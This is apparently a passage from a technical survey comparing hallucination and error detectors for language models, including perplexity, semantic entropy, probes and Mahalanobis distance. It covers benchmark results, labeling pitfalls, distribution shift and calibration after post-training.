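| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common misconceptions |
| SQuAD v2 | Find an answer in a passage, or notice that the passage has none |
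| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several documents |
| CoQA | Answer a series of questions in a conversation |
| HaluEval-QA | Answer a question from supplied text |
| RAGTruth | Write a response that retrieved documents support |
| XSum | Summarise a document in one sentence |
| GSM8K, SVAMP | Solve mathematical word problems |
| TheoremQA | Apply a theorem to a mathematical or scientific problem |
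| HumanEval, MBPP | Write a short Python function |
| xLAM-Agent | Choose a software tool and write the command that calls it |
| Belebele | Answer multiple-choice questions about passages in many languages |

For the detectors that compare samples, each model generated five more responses to every prompt at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini labelled the original responses, including the Python functions, by comparing them with reference answers. It could therefore mislabel a correct function that differed from the reference.

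Perplexity is the detector in the benchmark most similar to maximum softmax probability (MSP). The benchmark does not include ODIN, the product of the token probabilities, or their minimum.

### Question answering

The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, over the first eight datasets. SAPLMA and MIND are probes, small classifiers that use hidden states to predict whether an answer is wrong.

| Detector | What it needs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
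|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 76.0 | 67.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference | Five samples | 73.7 | 62.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Five samples | 72.9 | 60.2 |
| Self-evaluation | One more response | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Verbalised confidence | One very short response | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples and their probabilities | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and labelled answers | 81.0 | 74.0 |
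| MIND | Hidden states and labelled answers | 77.5 | 78.3 |

On all four models, perplexity did at least as well as every detector that compares multiple responses, even though it needs only one. Self-evaluation, the main alternative among the output-confidence scores, scored 7 points higher than perplexity on Qwen3-14B and 10 points higher on Qwen3-8B, but lower on both Llama models. An operator therefore can't choose between the two without testing them on the model being used.

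The probes did best, but they had the advantage of training on labelled answers, while perplexity used no labels. Li and colleagues trained the probes on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20% of the same dataset. MIND was designed to learn without correctness labels, but the benchmark's version uses them.

Access to hidden states wasn't enough to detect errors well without labels. CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true from false without using labels, reached only 55.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. Over all tasks with Llama-3.2-3B, black-box detectors averaged 66.1, grey-box detectors 66.5 and white-box detectors 65.9. The white-box figure combines MIND at 75.5 with CCS at 56.7.

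### Summaries, mathematics, code and tool use

The ranking changes with the task. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | RAGTruth | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 70.8 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 63.8 | 83.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference | 71.3 | 64.4 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 66.5 |
| Self-evaluation | 73.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 68.7 | 62.9 |
| Entropy over samples | 68.5 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 67.4 |
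| Semantic entropy | 51.3 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Verbalised confidence | 61.2 | 55.9 | 66.4 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| SAPLMA | 78.0 | 66.6 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 93.2 |

Perplexity was by far the best of these output scores for tool use. Tool calls are short and have a fixed format, so most of the model's uncertainty is probably about which tool to call or what values to pass. They contain little routine prose that would lower the average uncertainty per token.

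The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses natural language inference (NLI) did well on mathematics but was close to guessing on code. Its NLI model was trained on ordinary sentences, so it is poorly suited to judging whether one program contradicts another. Comparing the same samples with BERTScore instead gave 67.4 on code.

No detector did well on summaries. The best, a probe called PRISM, reached 67.7.

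Some of these differences are too uncertain to interpret. Li and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for some of the Llama-3.2-3B results. On TriviaQA, which had 1,964 test answers, perplexity's AUROC was 83.1 (81.3 to 84.9). On HumanEval, which had only 33 test answers, it was 52.6 (29.6 to 77.4).

Accurate models create a similar problem because they make few errors to detect. With Qwen3-14B on SVAMP, self-evaluation reached an AUROC of 99.85. Nearly all the AUROCs for that model and dataset are multiples of 1/675, which fits a test set of 135 right answers and five wrong ones. With so few errors, one more could have changed the ranking of the methods.

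### Results on a 70-billion-parameter model

The appendix reports Llama-3.3-70B's results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, SQuAD, ARC-Challenge, HaluEval-QA, HumanEval and MBPP. The published AUROCs can be averaged over those seven datasets to compare the model with the two smaller Llama models.

| Detector | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 67 | 74 | 72 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference | 67 | 70 | 64 |
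| Semantic entropy | 65 | 63 | 62 |
| Verbalised confidence | 61 | 68 | 71 |
| Self-evaluation | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| SAPLMA | 77 | 81 | 76 |
| MIND | 76 | 76 | 80 |

The two methods that ask the model about its own answer improved at each step, but the detectors that compare samples did not. On TriviaQA, for example, SelfCheckGPT's inference version rose from 84.5 to 92.0, then fell to 72.0.

These three models come from separate Llama releases, so they differ in more than size. They also make different errors, so the set of wrong answers to detect was different for each model. The pattern is consistent with larger models being better at evaluating their own answers, but three models are too few to establish this.

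### Why no AUROC is below 50

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose the direction of each detector's score, separately for each dataset. If high scores went with right answers, they reversed the scale, so an AUROC of 40 became 60. According to the appendix, this is why none of the AUROCs in the main results is below 50, although several detectors performed close to chance and random variation should have put some of them lower.

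An operator can't tell whether to reverse a score's direction without labelled answers. Reversing perplexity on SQuAD would change Qiao and colleagues' AUROC from 39 to 61, but a user who treated high perplexity as a sign of error, as is usual, would have flagged wrong answers less often than right ones.

The reversal inflates the scores of weak detectors most on small test sets. HumanEval's 33 answers appear to have split 23 to 10 for Llama-3.2-3B. A detector that scored answers at random would average about 59 on such a set after the reversal, compared with about 51 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy's 50.9 on mathematics is therefore no better than guessing, and the same may be true of many of the code results in the 50s. The reversal is unlikely to explain perplexity's 76.0 on question answering, because perplexity would have had to score far below chance before the reversal on one dataset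 after another.

### Labels that penalise long answers

OpenHalDet at least used a language model to judge answers, whereas many earlier studies used ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It then calculates F1, the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence and the fraction of the reference's words in it. Studies commonly mark an answer as correct if F1 is at least 0.3.

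This rule marks many correct answers as wrong. If the reference is the single word "Columbia" and an n-word answer contains it, F1 is 2/(n + 1). A five-word answer scores 0.33 and a six-word answer scores 0.29, so "The capital of the state is Columbia" counts as wrong.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 of Mistral 7B's answers. The annotators agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

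Changing the labels greatly affected some detectors' scores. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, perplexity's AUROC fell from 85.2 with ROUGE-L labels to 58.4 with GPT-4o-mini labels. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy fell less, from 83.6 to 72.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity's AUROC hardly changed on NQ-Open and rose on TriviaQA, so ROUGE-L labels don't always give perplexity a higher score.

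*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) explains when labeling errors distort a ranking of detectors. Errors unrelated to a detector's score only add noise. If half the answers are right and the judge reverses 10% of the labels at random, an AUROC of 80 becomes 74 and an AUROC of 70 becomes 66, so the better detector stays ahead. The ranking can change when the same property affects both the labels and the score. For example, if the judge marks long answers wrong and a detector also scores long answers as likely errors, the detector gets credit for flagging answers that were right.

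Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four datasets and four models, using seven ways of marking answers. Answer length alone was competitive with real detectors when answers were marked by word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when language models marked them. The language models' marks also agreed most closely with those of human annotators in a separate check of 450 answers.

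Answer length may still carry some information. Using GPT-4o-mini's labels, Janiak and colleagues found that length alone had an average AUROC of 69.3 for Mistral, compared with 63.5 for perplexity and 73.2 for semantic entropy. For Llama, length reached 67.1, well below perplexity's 78.4. They suggest that a model elaborates to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. A new detector should therefore outperform answer length before researchers credit it with detecting anything subtler.

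Researchers can also favour their own method through their choice of labels. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) counted how often each detector ranked in the top three, first using results averaged over several language model judges and then using whichever marking method most helped that detector. Perplexity's top-three rate rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and minimum token probability's rose from 12.5% to 50%.

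Language model judges vary too. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 4 points in some tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, and using four judges roughly halved it. OpenHalDet used one judge, so a gap of 2 or 3 points on a single dataset is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

### One model, one dataset, two rankings

Janiak et al. and OpenHalDet both tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they found different detectors to be best. The last column shows Janiak et al.'s results with five example questions and answers in the prompt.

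| Detector | OpenHalDet | Janiak and colleagues, no examples | Janiak and colleagues, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 91.0 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 70.9 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| Entropy over samples | 73.9 | 63.6 | 82.9 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the detection score of entropy over samples by 19 points and that of semantic entropy by less than two. Examples lead the model to answer in a standard form, so the samples differ less in wording and length. Semantic entropy already ignores differences in wording, so it benefits less.

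The handling of refusals may explain part of perplexity's lead in OpenHalDet. Janiak and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a hallucination, while OpenHalDet excluded such responses. A refusal is often a stock phrase made of probable tokens, so a perplexity-based detector would classify it as safe, which Janiak and colleagues would score as an error. Excluding refusals makes sense if the operator only wants to check attempted answers. But the test set then depends on which questions the model refuses, so two models can be tested on questions of different difficulty.

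Janiak and colleagues drew ten samples per question, while OpenHalDet drew five. OpenHalDet also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together had 90% of the probability, which removes unlikely answers and some of the disagreement that these detectors measure.

The way OpenHalDet weights samples may have hurt semantic entropy's results the most. The benchmark's implementation weights each sample in proportion to the probability of its whole text. If one sample has a log-probability of −5 and another −15, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight. Long responses usually have much lower probabilities than short ones, so one short sample can receive almost all the weight. Semantic entropy is then close to zero even if the other four samples contradict the short one.

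Ielanskyi and colleagues' results support this explanation. With the averaged judges, semantic entropy finished in the top three 56% of the time using length-adjusted probabilities and 12.5% of the time using unadjusted ones. OpenHalDet's low figures are therefore weak evidence against grouping answers by meaning. They more strongly suggest that the method is easy to set up badly.

### What the extra samples cost

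Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama-3.2-3B on one graphics processor. Perplexity added 4.5 seconds per 100 examples, and verbalised confidence added 10.9. Self-evaluation added 174 seconds because the model generated an average of 68 tokens before giving its verdict. SelfCheckGPT's inference version added 441 seconds and semantic entropy added 444, and both spent nearly all of that time generating the five samples.

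The practical gap is smaller than the difference between 4.5 and 441 seconds suggests, because the model also has to write the original answer with either method. If that takes about a fifth as long as generating five samples, SelfCheckGPT takes roughly six times as long as perplexity in total. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Comparing samples takes extra computation but didn't reliably improve detection. With Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT's inference version gained about three points over perplexity on mathematics, and entropy over samples gained seven on code. On question answering and tool use, every detector that compares samples did worse than perplexity.

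### Finding the error within an answer

OpenHalDet scores whole responses, which is of limited use for long ones. A biography with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely invented, and the reader can't tell from a high score what to check.

LM-Polygraph is an older benchmark that also scores individual claims. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) covers more than two dozen methods and eleven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. In this paper, "MSP" means maximum sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities, and not maximum softmax probability.

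A claim's score is the product of the probabilities of only the tokens that express it. Most methods that compare samples have no claim-level version, because another sample may not mention the claim.

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) examines hallucination detection at the level of single words and short phrases. Its dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 of these units, called entities, which include ordinary words as well as names and dates. About 15% of the entities are hallucinated, or 18 of the 120 in an average biography, so a detector that flagged only the biography as a whole would leave the reader to find them.

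The table shows how well five scores, computed from Llama3-8B's probabilities, detected the hallucinated entities. All figures are percentages. The last two columns use the threshold that gave each score its best balance of precision and recall.

| Score | AUROC | AUPR (guessing: 15) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 57 | 17 | 18 | 74 |
| Entropy | 57 | 18 | 17 | 86 |
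| Claim-conditioned probability | 57 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| SAR | 67 | 27 | 26 | 51 |
| Focus | 78 | 40 | 38 | 66 |

Claim-conditioned probability compares likely alternatives for each token by meaning, and SAR gives more weight to tokens that change the sentence's meaning. Focus scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare they are, and raises a token's uncertainty score when it draws on uncertain earlier tokens.

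Plain token probability was barely better than guessing at detecting hallucinations, and about four in five of its flags were false alarms. One reason is that the models were least certain at the start of a sentence, while hallucinations were more common near the end. Only 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. The models grew more confident as earlier words, true or false, narrowed the choice of later ones.

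The test is also harder than normal use because ChatGPT, not Llama, wrote the biographies. Llama's probabilities measure how likely Llama was to produce the same words, not ChatGPT's uncertainty when generating them. Yeh and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens in an entity. For longer names, this would weaken the first-token signal that Snel and Oh found.

Focus's lead comes partly from ignoring words such as "is" and "to", which are rarely hallucinated. This filter removes many false alarms, but it doesn't help distinguish a false name from a true one. Among named entities, Focus missed few hallucinations but wrongly flagged many correct names, such as the film title *A Bronx Tale* in an actress's biography.

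Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 17 models and found that the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Using a larger model from the same family usually changed the results by less than one percentage point. The exception was Focus with Gemma 2, whose AUROC was 12 points higher with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion. All five scores did worst on the most accurate biographies, where fewer than one entity in ten was false. Even at the best threshold, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) was only about 0.2.

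## Results under distribution shift

In text, a covariate shift usually means a new source or style, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given restaurant reviews. A semantic shift means a new topic or class, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A few papers, such as *HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025), use "distribution shift" differently. *HALLUSHIFT* applies the term to changes between a model's layers.

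### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Some studies test whether a score identifies unfamiliar inputs, and others test whether it predicts errors on them. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, the first kind of study would test whether the score identifies text unlike the training reviews, and the second would test whether it predicts which of those texts the classifier mislabels.

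| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A film review praises the acting, and the classifier answers "positive" | A sarcastic film review praises the cinema's comfortable seats, and the classifier answers "positive" |
| Unfamiliar input | A restaurant review praises the soup, and the classifier answers "positive" | A post asks how to repair a motorcycle, and the classifier answers "positive" |

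A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the examples in the bottom row, and an error detector should flag those in the right-hand column. Only one of the two detectors should therefore flag the sarcastic film review, and only the other should flag the restaurant review.

### Tests on classifiers, 2020 to 2021

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) was the first large comparison on text, and it used models that are now old. The models were trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews and then given text from five unrelated sources, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The task made no sense for this text, so the experiment measured recognition of unfamiliar inputs. The table gives MSP's results in percent. The last column is the share of film reviews wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar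 texts.

| Network | Mean AUROC | AUROC on newsgroup posts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.2 | 17 | 88.4 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 49.3 | 44 | 92.2 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 72.5 | 64 | 63.1 |
| BERT Base | 88.1 | 83 | 33.0 |
| BERT Large | 88.4 | 87 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | 88.7 | 90 | 43.0 |

The last three networks are transformers that were pretrained on large amounts of general text and then trained on film reviews. They did far better than the older designs, some of which usually gave higher confidence to newsgroup posts than to film reviews. The larger BERT was hardly better than the smaller one. However, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) found pretrained transformers less robust than older models on noisy data.

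Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested error prediction directly in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT to find answers in SQuAD passages, then tested it on equal mixes of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and, depending on the collection, 18% to 48% of the others. Withholding every answer to a question from outside SQuAD would therefore have discarded many correct answers.

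When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on other questions. A single MSP threshold accepts or rejects both groups of answers together, so it accepts too many wrong answers to the questions from outside SQuAD. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all came from outside it, MSP detected errors about as well as a detector trained to do so.

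Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect errors from the top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. Its training data came from SQuAD and a second collection, different from the one used in the test. On a mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions, the classifier let the model answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for MSP and 75% for a perfect ranking. Training the classifier on SQuAD alone gave 54%, so most of the gain over MSP did not require unfamiliar examples.

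Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, separated the two kinds of shift. They compared the MSP of a RoBERTa classifier with the perplexity that GPT-2 gave to the input, after fine-tuning both models on the familiar data. (Most perplexity scores discussed so far measure the model's answer instead.)

Their argument divides a text x into semantic features s, which depend on the correct label y, and background features b, which don't. If s and b are independent, then

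p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(y), but p(x) = p(s) p(b)

The background features cancel out of the label's probability but still affect the probability of the text. In theory, a change of style should therefore raise perplexity without affecting MSP. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for recognising the unfamiliar text. SNLI and RTE are datasets of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether one sentence implies the other.

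| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | MSP | Accuracy, familiar to unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 | 93.8 to 94.4 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 90.1 to 67.5 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 75.1 to 82.0 |

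MSP did better than perplexity on both pairs with new topics or classes, while perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a new source. For an operator who wants to catch errors, MSP's weak results on new sources are partly desirable. The film classifier was just as accurate on Yelp reviews, so flagging them all would mostly have flagged correct answers. MSP was more sensitive to the shift from SNLI to RTE, where accuracy fell by 23 points.

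Both scores had trouble with text designed to mislead. When "and true is true" was added five times to a sentence, MSP scored 51.6, near chance, and perplexity scored only 19.6, because repetition makes text easier to predict. Another test used pairs of sentences that shared many words but in which one didn't imply the other. The classifier had learned to treat shared words as a sign of implication, so it was overconfident and MSP reached only 55.0.

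### Summaries and translations

The perplexity of generated text is a poor guide to whether the input resembled the training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles and gave it documents from five other sources. Perplexity distinguished Reddit stories from BBC articles with an AUROC of 91, but its AUROC was 42 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that a model can easily produce with high confidence. For a translation model tested on nine other sets of sentences, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 34 to 66.

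Ren and colleagues proposed a score based on embeddings. They averaged the final hidden states of a text to get one vector z, and measured its distance from the training texts, whose vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance (squared, in the usual definition). It gives more weight to a difference in a direction in which the training texts vary little. They then subtracted the distance to a broad sample of general text, MD₀:

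RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

A negative relative distance means the text is closer to the training domain than to general text. This distance had AUROCs of 96 to 100 on the five sources when applied to the summaries. When applied to the sentences to be translated, it had AUROCs of 80 to 97 on eight of the nine sets but only 39 on legal text. Legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other set, and the model translated it well, so an error detector should flag little of it.

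They also tested how well the scores predicted output quality. Human raters graded 100 summaries from each of four sources, including the BBC. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of summary pairs whose order by score matches their order by human rating, minus the share whose orders are opposite.

| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
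| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On a chat dataset, perplexity's τ fell to 0.068. To combine the scores, the researchers converted each one to a percentile rank and added the ranks. They then withheld the outputs with the worst totals, which they called selective generation. This method removed summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and kept nearly all the news summaries until it had withheld about 30% of all outputs.

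Distance was almost useless for ranking the BBC summaries against each other. It helped by distinguishing sources the model summarized well from those it summarized badly, so an operator whose documents all come from one familiar source would gain little by adding it.

### LLaMA models of four sizes

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The harder tests used customer requests about banking or travel, with half the request types in each area treated as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar. They computed MSP from the first token of each class name, and a cosine score from the angles between the hidden state of the input's last token and those of familiar examples. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

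| Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B | 7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, banking | 72 | 74 | 73 | 82 | 94 |
| MSP, travel | 58 | 64 | 65 | 74 | 94 |
| Cosine, banking | 89 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 96 |
| Cosine, travel | 89 | 92 | 93 | 98 | 98 |

Larger models gave better results, but fine-tuning the smallest one on the familiar requests improved MSP more than switching to the largest model did. Without fine-tuning, the models often failed to answer with a class name, so the probabilities of those names were not very informative.

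When the unfamiliar text came from an entirely different dataset, the cosine score reached at least 99 at every model size. MSP ranged from 44 to 94 and didn't improve steadily with size. These figures all measure recognition of unfamiliar inputs, not whether larger models are better at flagging their own wrong answers.

### Defining unfamiliar text for a large model

In these experiments, the familiar data came from small, known datasets. The training data of current language models are vast and usually secret, so outsiders can rarely check whether an input is new. Researchers instead use inputs that are likely to be new, such as text on a specialised subject, text written after the training data were collected, or text in a language that is rare online. Even these may not be new to the model. A news article from last week may repeat a story from years ago, and a medical question may be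 routine for a model trained on many medical papers.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, avoids the problem by defining unfamiliar text as text that differs from a chosen reference set, whether or not the model saw similar text in training. Unfamiliarity can also be measured by a statement's perplexity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this measure on OLMo, whose training corpus is public, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in the corpus. But a benchmark that defines unfamiliarity by perplexity can't also test how well perplexity detects it.

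*AP-OOD* (2026) ran a more direct test with Pythia-160M, a small model whose training corpus, the Pile, is published. With the Pile as the familiar text, perplexity had a mean AUROC of 78 over five other sources, compared with 68 for Mahalanobis distance. This reverses the order that Ren and colleagues found, perhaps because a single mean and covariance describe BBC news much better than a corpus of many kinds of text. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 48 on reports to 99 on tweets. A new method that uses attention to combine token embeddings averaged 87.

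Differences in length or format could explain part of the near-perfect results when familiar and unfamiliar text come from different datasets. Saghir adapted a published hidden-state score to separate spam from ordinary text messages with Qwen3-0.6B, and got an AUROC of 92. Comparing only messages of similar length reduced it to 53, barely better than guessing.

Distance can even rank inputs backwards. On hateful and ordinary tweets of similar length, a classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 64, but distance from the ordinary tweets had an AUROC of 44 with the same features. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre from the reference plus the group's spread. For example, if ordinary tweets have a squared centre distance of 0 and a spread of 10, and hateful tweets have a squared centre distance of 2 and a spread of 6, the averages are 10 and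 8, so the hateful tweets are ranked as more ordinary. Saghir found this pattern, a more distant centre with less spread, in the hateful tweets and in several other groups.

### Thresholds and trained detectors on new data

The detector that predicts errors best on familiar text may not be the best on new text. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared two models that mark names in financial text. The first was an encoder, which labels the words of an existing text. Its MSP predicted its errors with an AUROC of 92 on familiar text, but only 63 on news and 62 on tweets. The second was a generative model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its confidence in the marked words had a lower AUROC on familiar text (80), but a higher one on news (69) and tweets (72). Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 67 on news and 68 on tweets, and the answers with the highest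 agreement were unreliable on both.

Even if a score ranks new answers well, a threshold chosen on earlier data may no longer be suitable. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of all answers are right, 98% of the accepted answers will be right. If a harder subject reduces the share of right answers to 50%, only 92% of the accepted answers will be right, although the detector separates right from wrong as well as before.

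*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports a drop of this kind. The paper trained an additional output, called a confidence head, to predict whether an answer was right. The confidence head ranked answers better than every alternative on all six new datasets. But with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 95% to 88%. With a new threshold that restored 95% accuracy, the confidence head accepted only 20.7% of the answers. The other methods could accept at most 0.4% at that accuracy. Both percentages are best cases, because the paper chose each new threshold using the same answers it tested it on.

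A threshold can also become too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used labelled examples to set thresholds meant to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. A threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, accepted no answers from the Qwen and Gemma models when applied to the science questions of ARC. A threshold moved from NQ-Open to TriviaQA also accepted nothing, and the paper concludes that thresholds can't transfer between such datasets. But adding labelled TriviaQA examples didn't help, so the cause may instead have been the score or the error limit.

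Some thresholds do transfer between datasets. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that, for detectors that check individual claims against other sampled answers, using a threshold from another dataset lowered performance by at most 0.028. Using a threshold from a different detector lowered it much more. The comparison covered only two datasets of long answers, which are more alike than a multiple-choice test and a summary.

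Training a detector can make it more dependent on the data it was trained on. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), probes and separate models trained to judge answers improved calibration on familiar tasks, but the gain often disappeared on code and factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence probes did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Orgad and colleagues found similar limits for probes that predict errors.

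Recalibrated output scores can also be unreliable under distribution shift. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the best version of the method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities, when the test languages differed from those used for calibration. Another version, based on the relationship between token probability and agreement, did worse than raw probabilities when the mathematics tasks changed.

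### Normalising scores across subjects

Mixing subjects can ruin a detector even if it works on each one separately. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, wrote right and wrong responses to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and the number of times a word appeared in a list. They ran these responses through Llama 3.1 8B and computed three measures of its internal state:

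- The **hidden score** measures how widely the tokens' hidden states spread out at one layer. It is (1/m) Σ log λᵢ, where m is the number of tokens and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between their hidden states.
- Matrix entropy uses the same eigenvalues to measure how evenly the spread is shared between directions.
- The attention score measures how much each token draws on itself.

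The table gives AUROCs in percent for detecting the largest numerical errors, using the best layer in each case.

| Measure | Mathematics | History | Counting | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 92 | 69 | 53 | 57 |
| Matrix entropy | 92 | 56 | 53 | 56 |
| Attention score | 86 | 75 | 65 | 60 |

The measures differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. To remove the effect of the subject, Yeats and colleagues compared each response with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, computed the measure f for each copy, and took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the six results. The normalised score is

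f* = (f − μ) / σ

In an example from Yeats and colleagues, the original response gives 4 × 3 as 12, and the copies give numbers such as 13 and 9. If the original had a hidden score of 4.0 and the copies averaged 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, f* would be −3. A correct history answer might score 7.0 against an average of 7.3 with the same standard deviation. Its f* would also be −3, despite the much higher raw score. A wrong answer shouldn't score this far below its copies relative to their spread.

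On the mixed set, normalisation raised the AUROC on the smallest errors from 56 to 96 for the hidden score, from 55 to 96 for matrix entropy and from 55 to 89 for the attention score. The model must process six more copies of each response. Someone must first locate the answer and choose suitable alternatives, which is easy for whole numbers but harder for names or explanations.

The test also used errors the researchers had written. If a model produces 11 as the answer to 4 × 3, it may treat 11 as the natural answer and 12 as the outlier, and the normalised score could then make the error look correct. The experiment included no output-confidence score. Comparing the probability of "12" with those of nearby numbers would apply the same idea more simply and might work as well.

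## Model size, training and errors repeated in every sample

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. In early tests, larger base models were better calibrated, but post-training often made models overconfident. Post-training can also lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, and detectors that look for disagreement between samples miss such errors.

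### Early results on size and post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models chose between lettered options, and the researchers compared the probability a model gave each letter with how often that letter was correct. They summarised each comparison as an expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. A group with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70% has a gap of 10 percentage points.

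Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also when the prompt included worked examples. But calibration also depended on the question format. When "none of the above" replaced the last option, even the largest model chose it too rarely and its calibration got much worse.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. These models seemed very poorly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. RLHF had apparently made the probabilities too extreme in a fairly uniform way. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct.

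OpenAI found the same pattern in GPT-4, whose ECE was higher after post-training, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also says the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so a general loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the rise in ECE.

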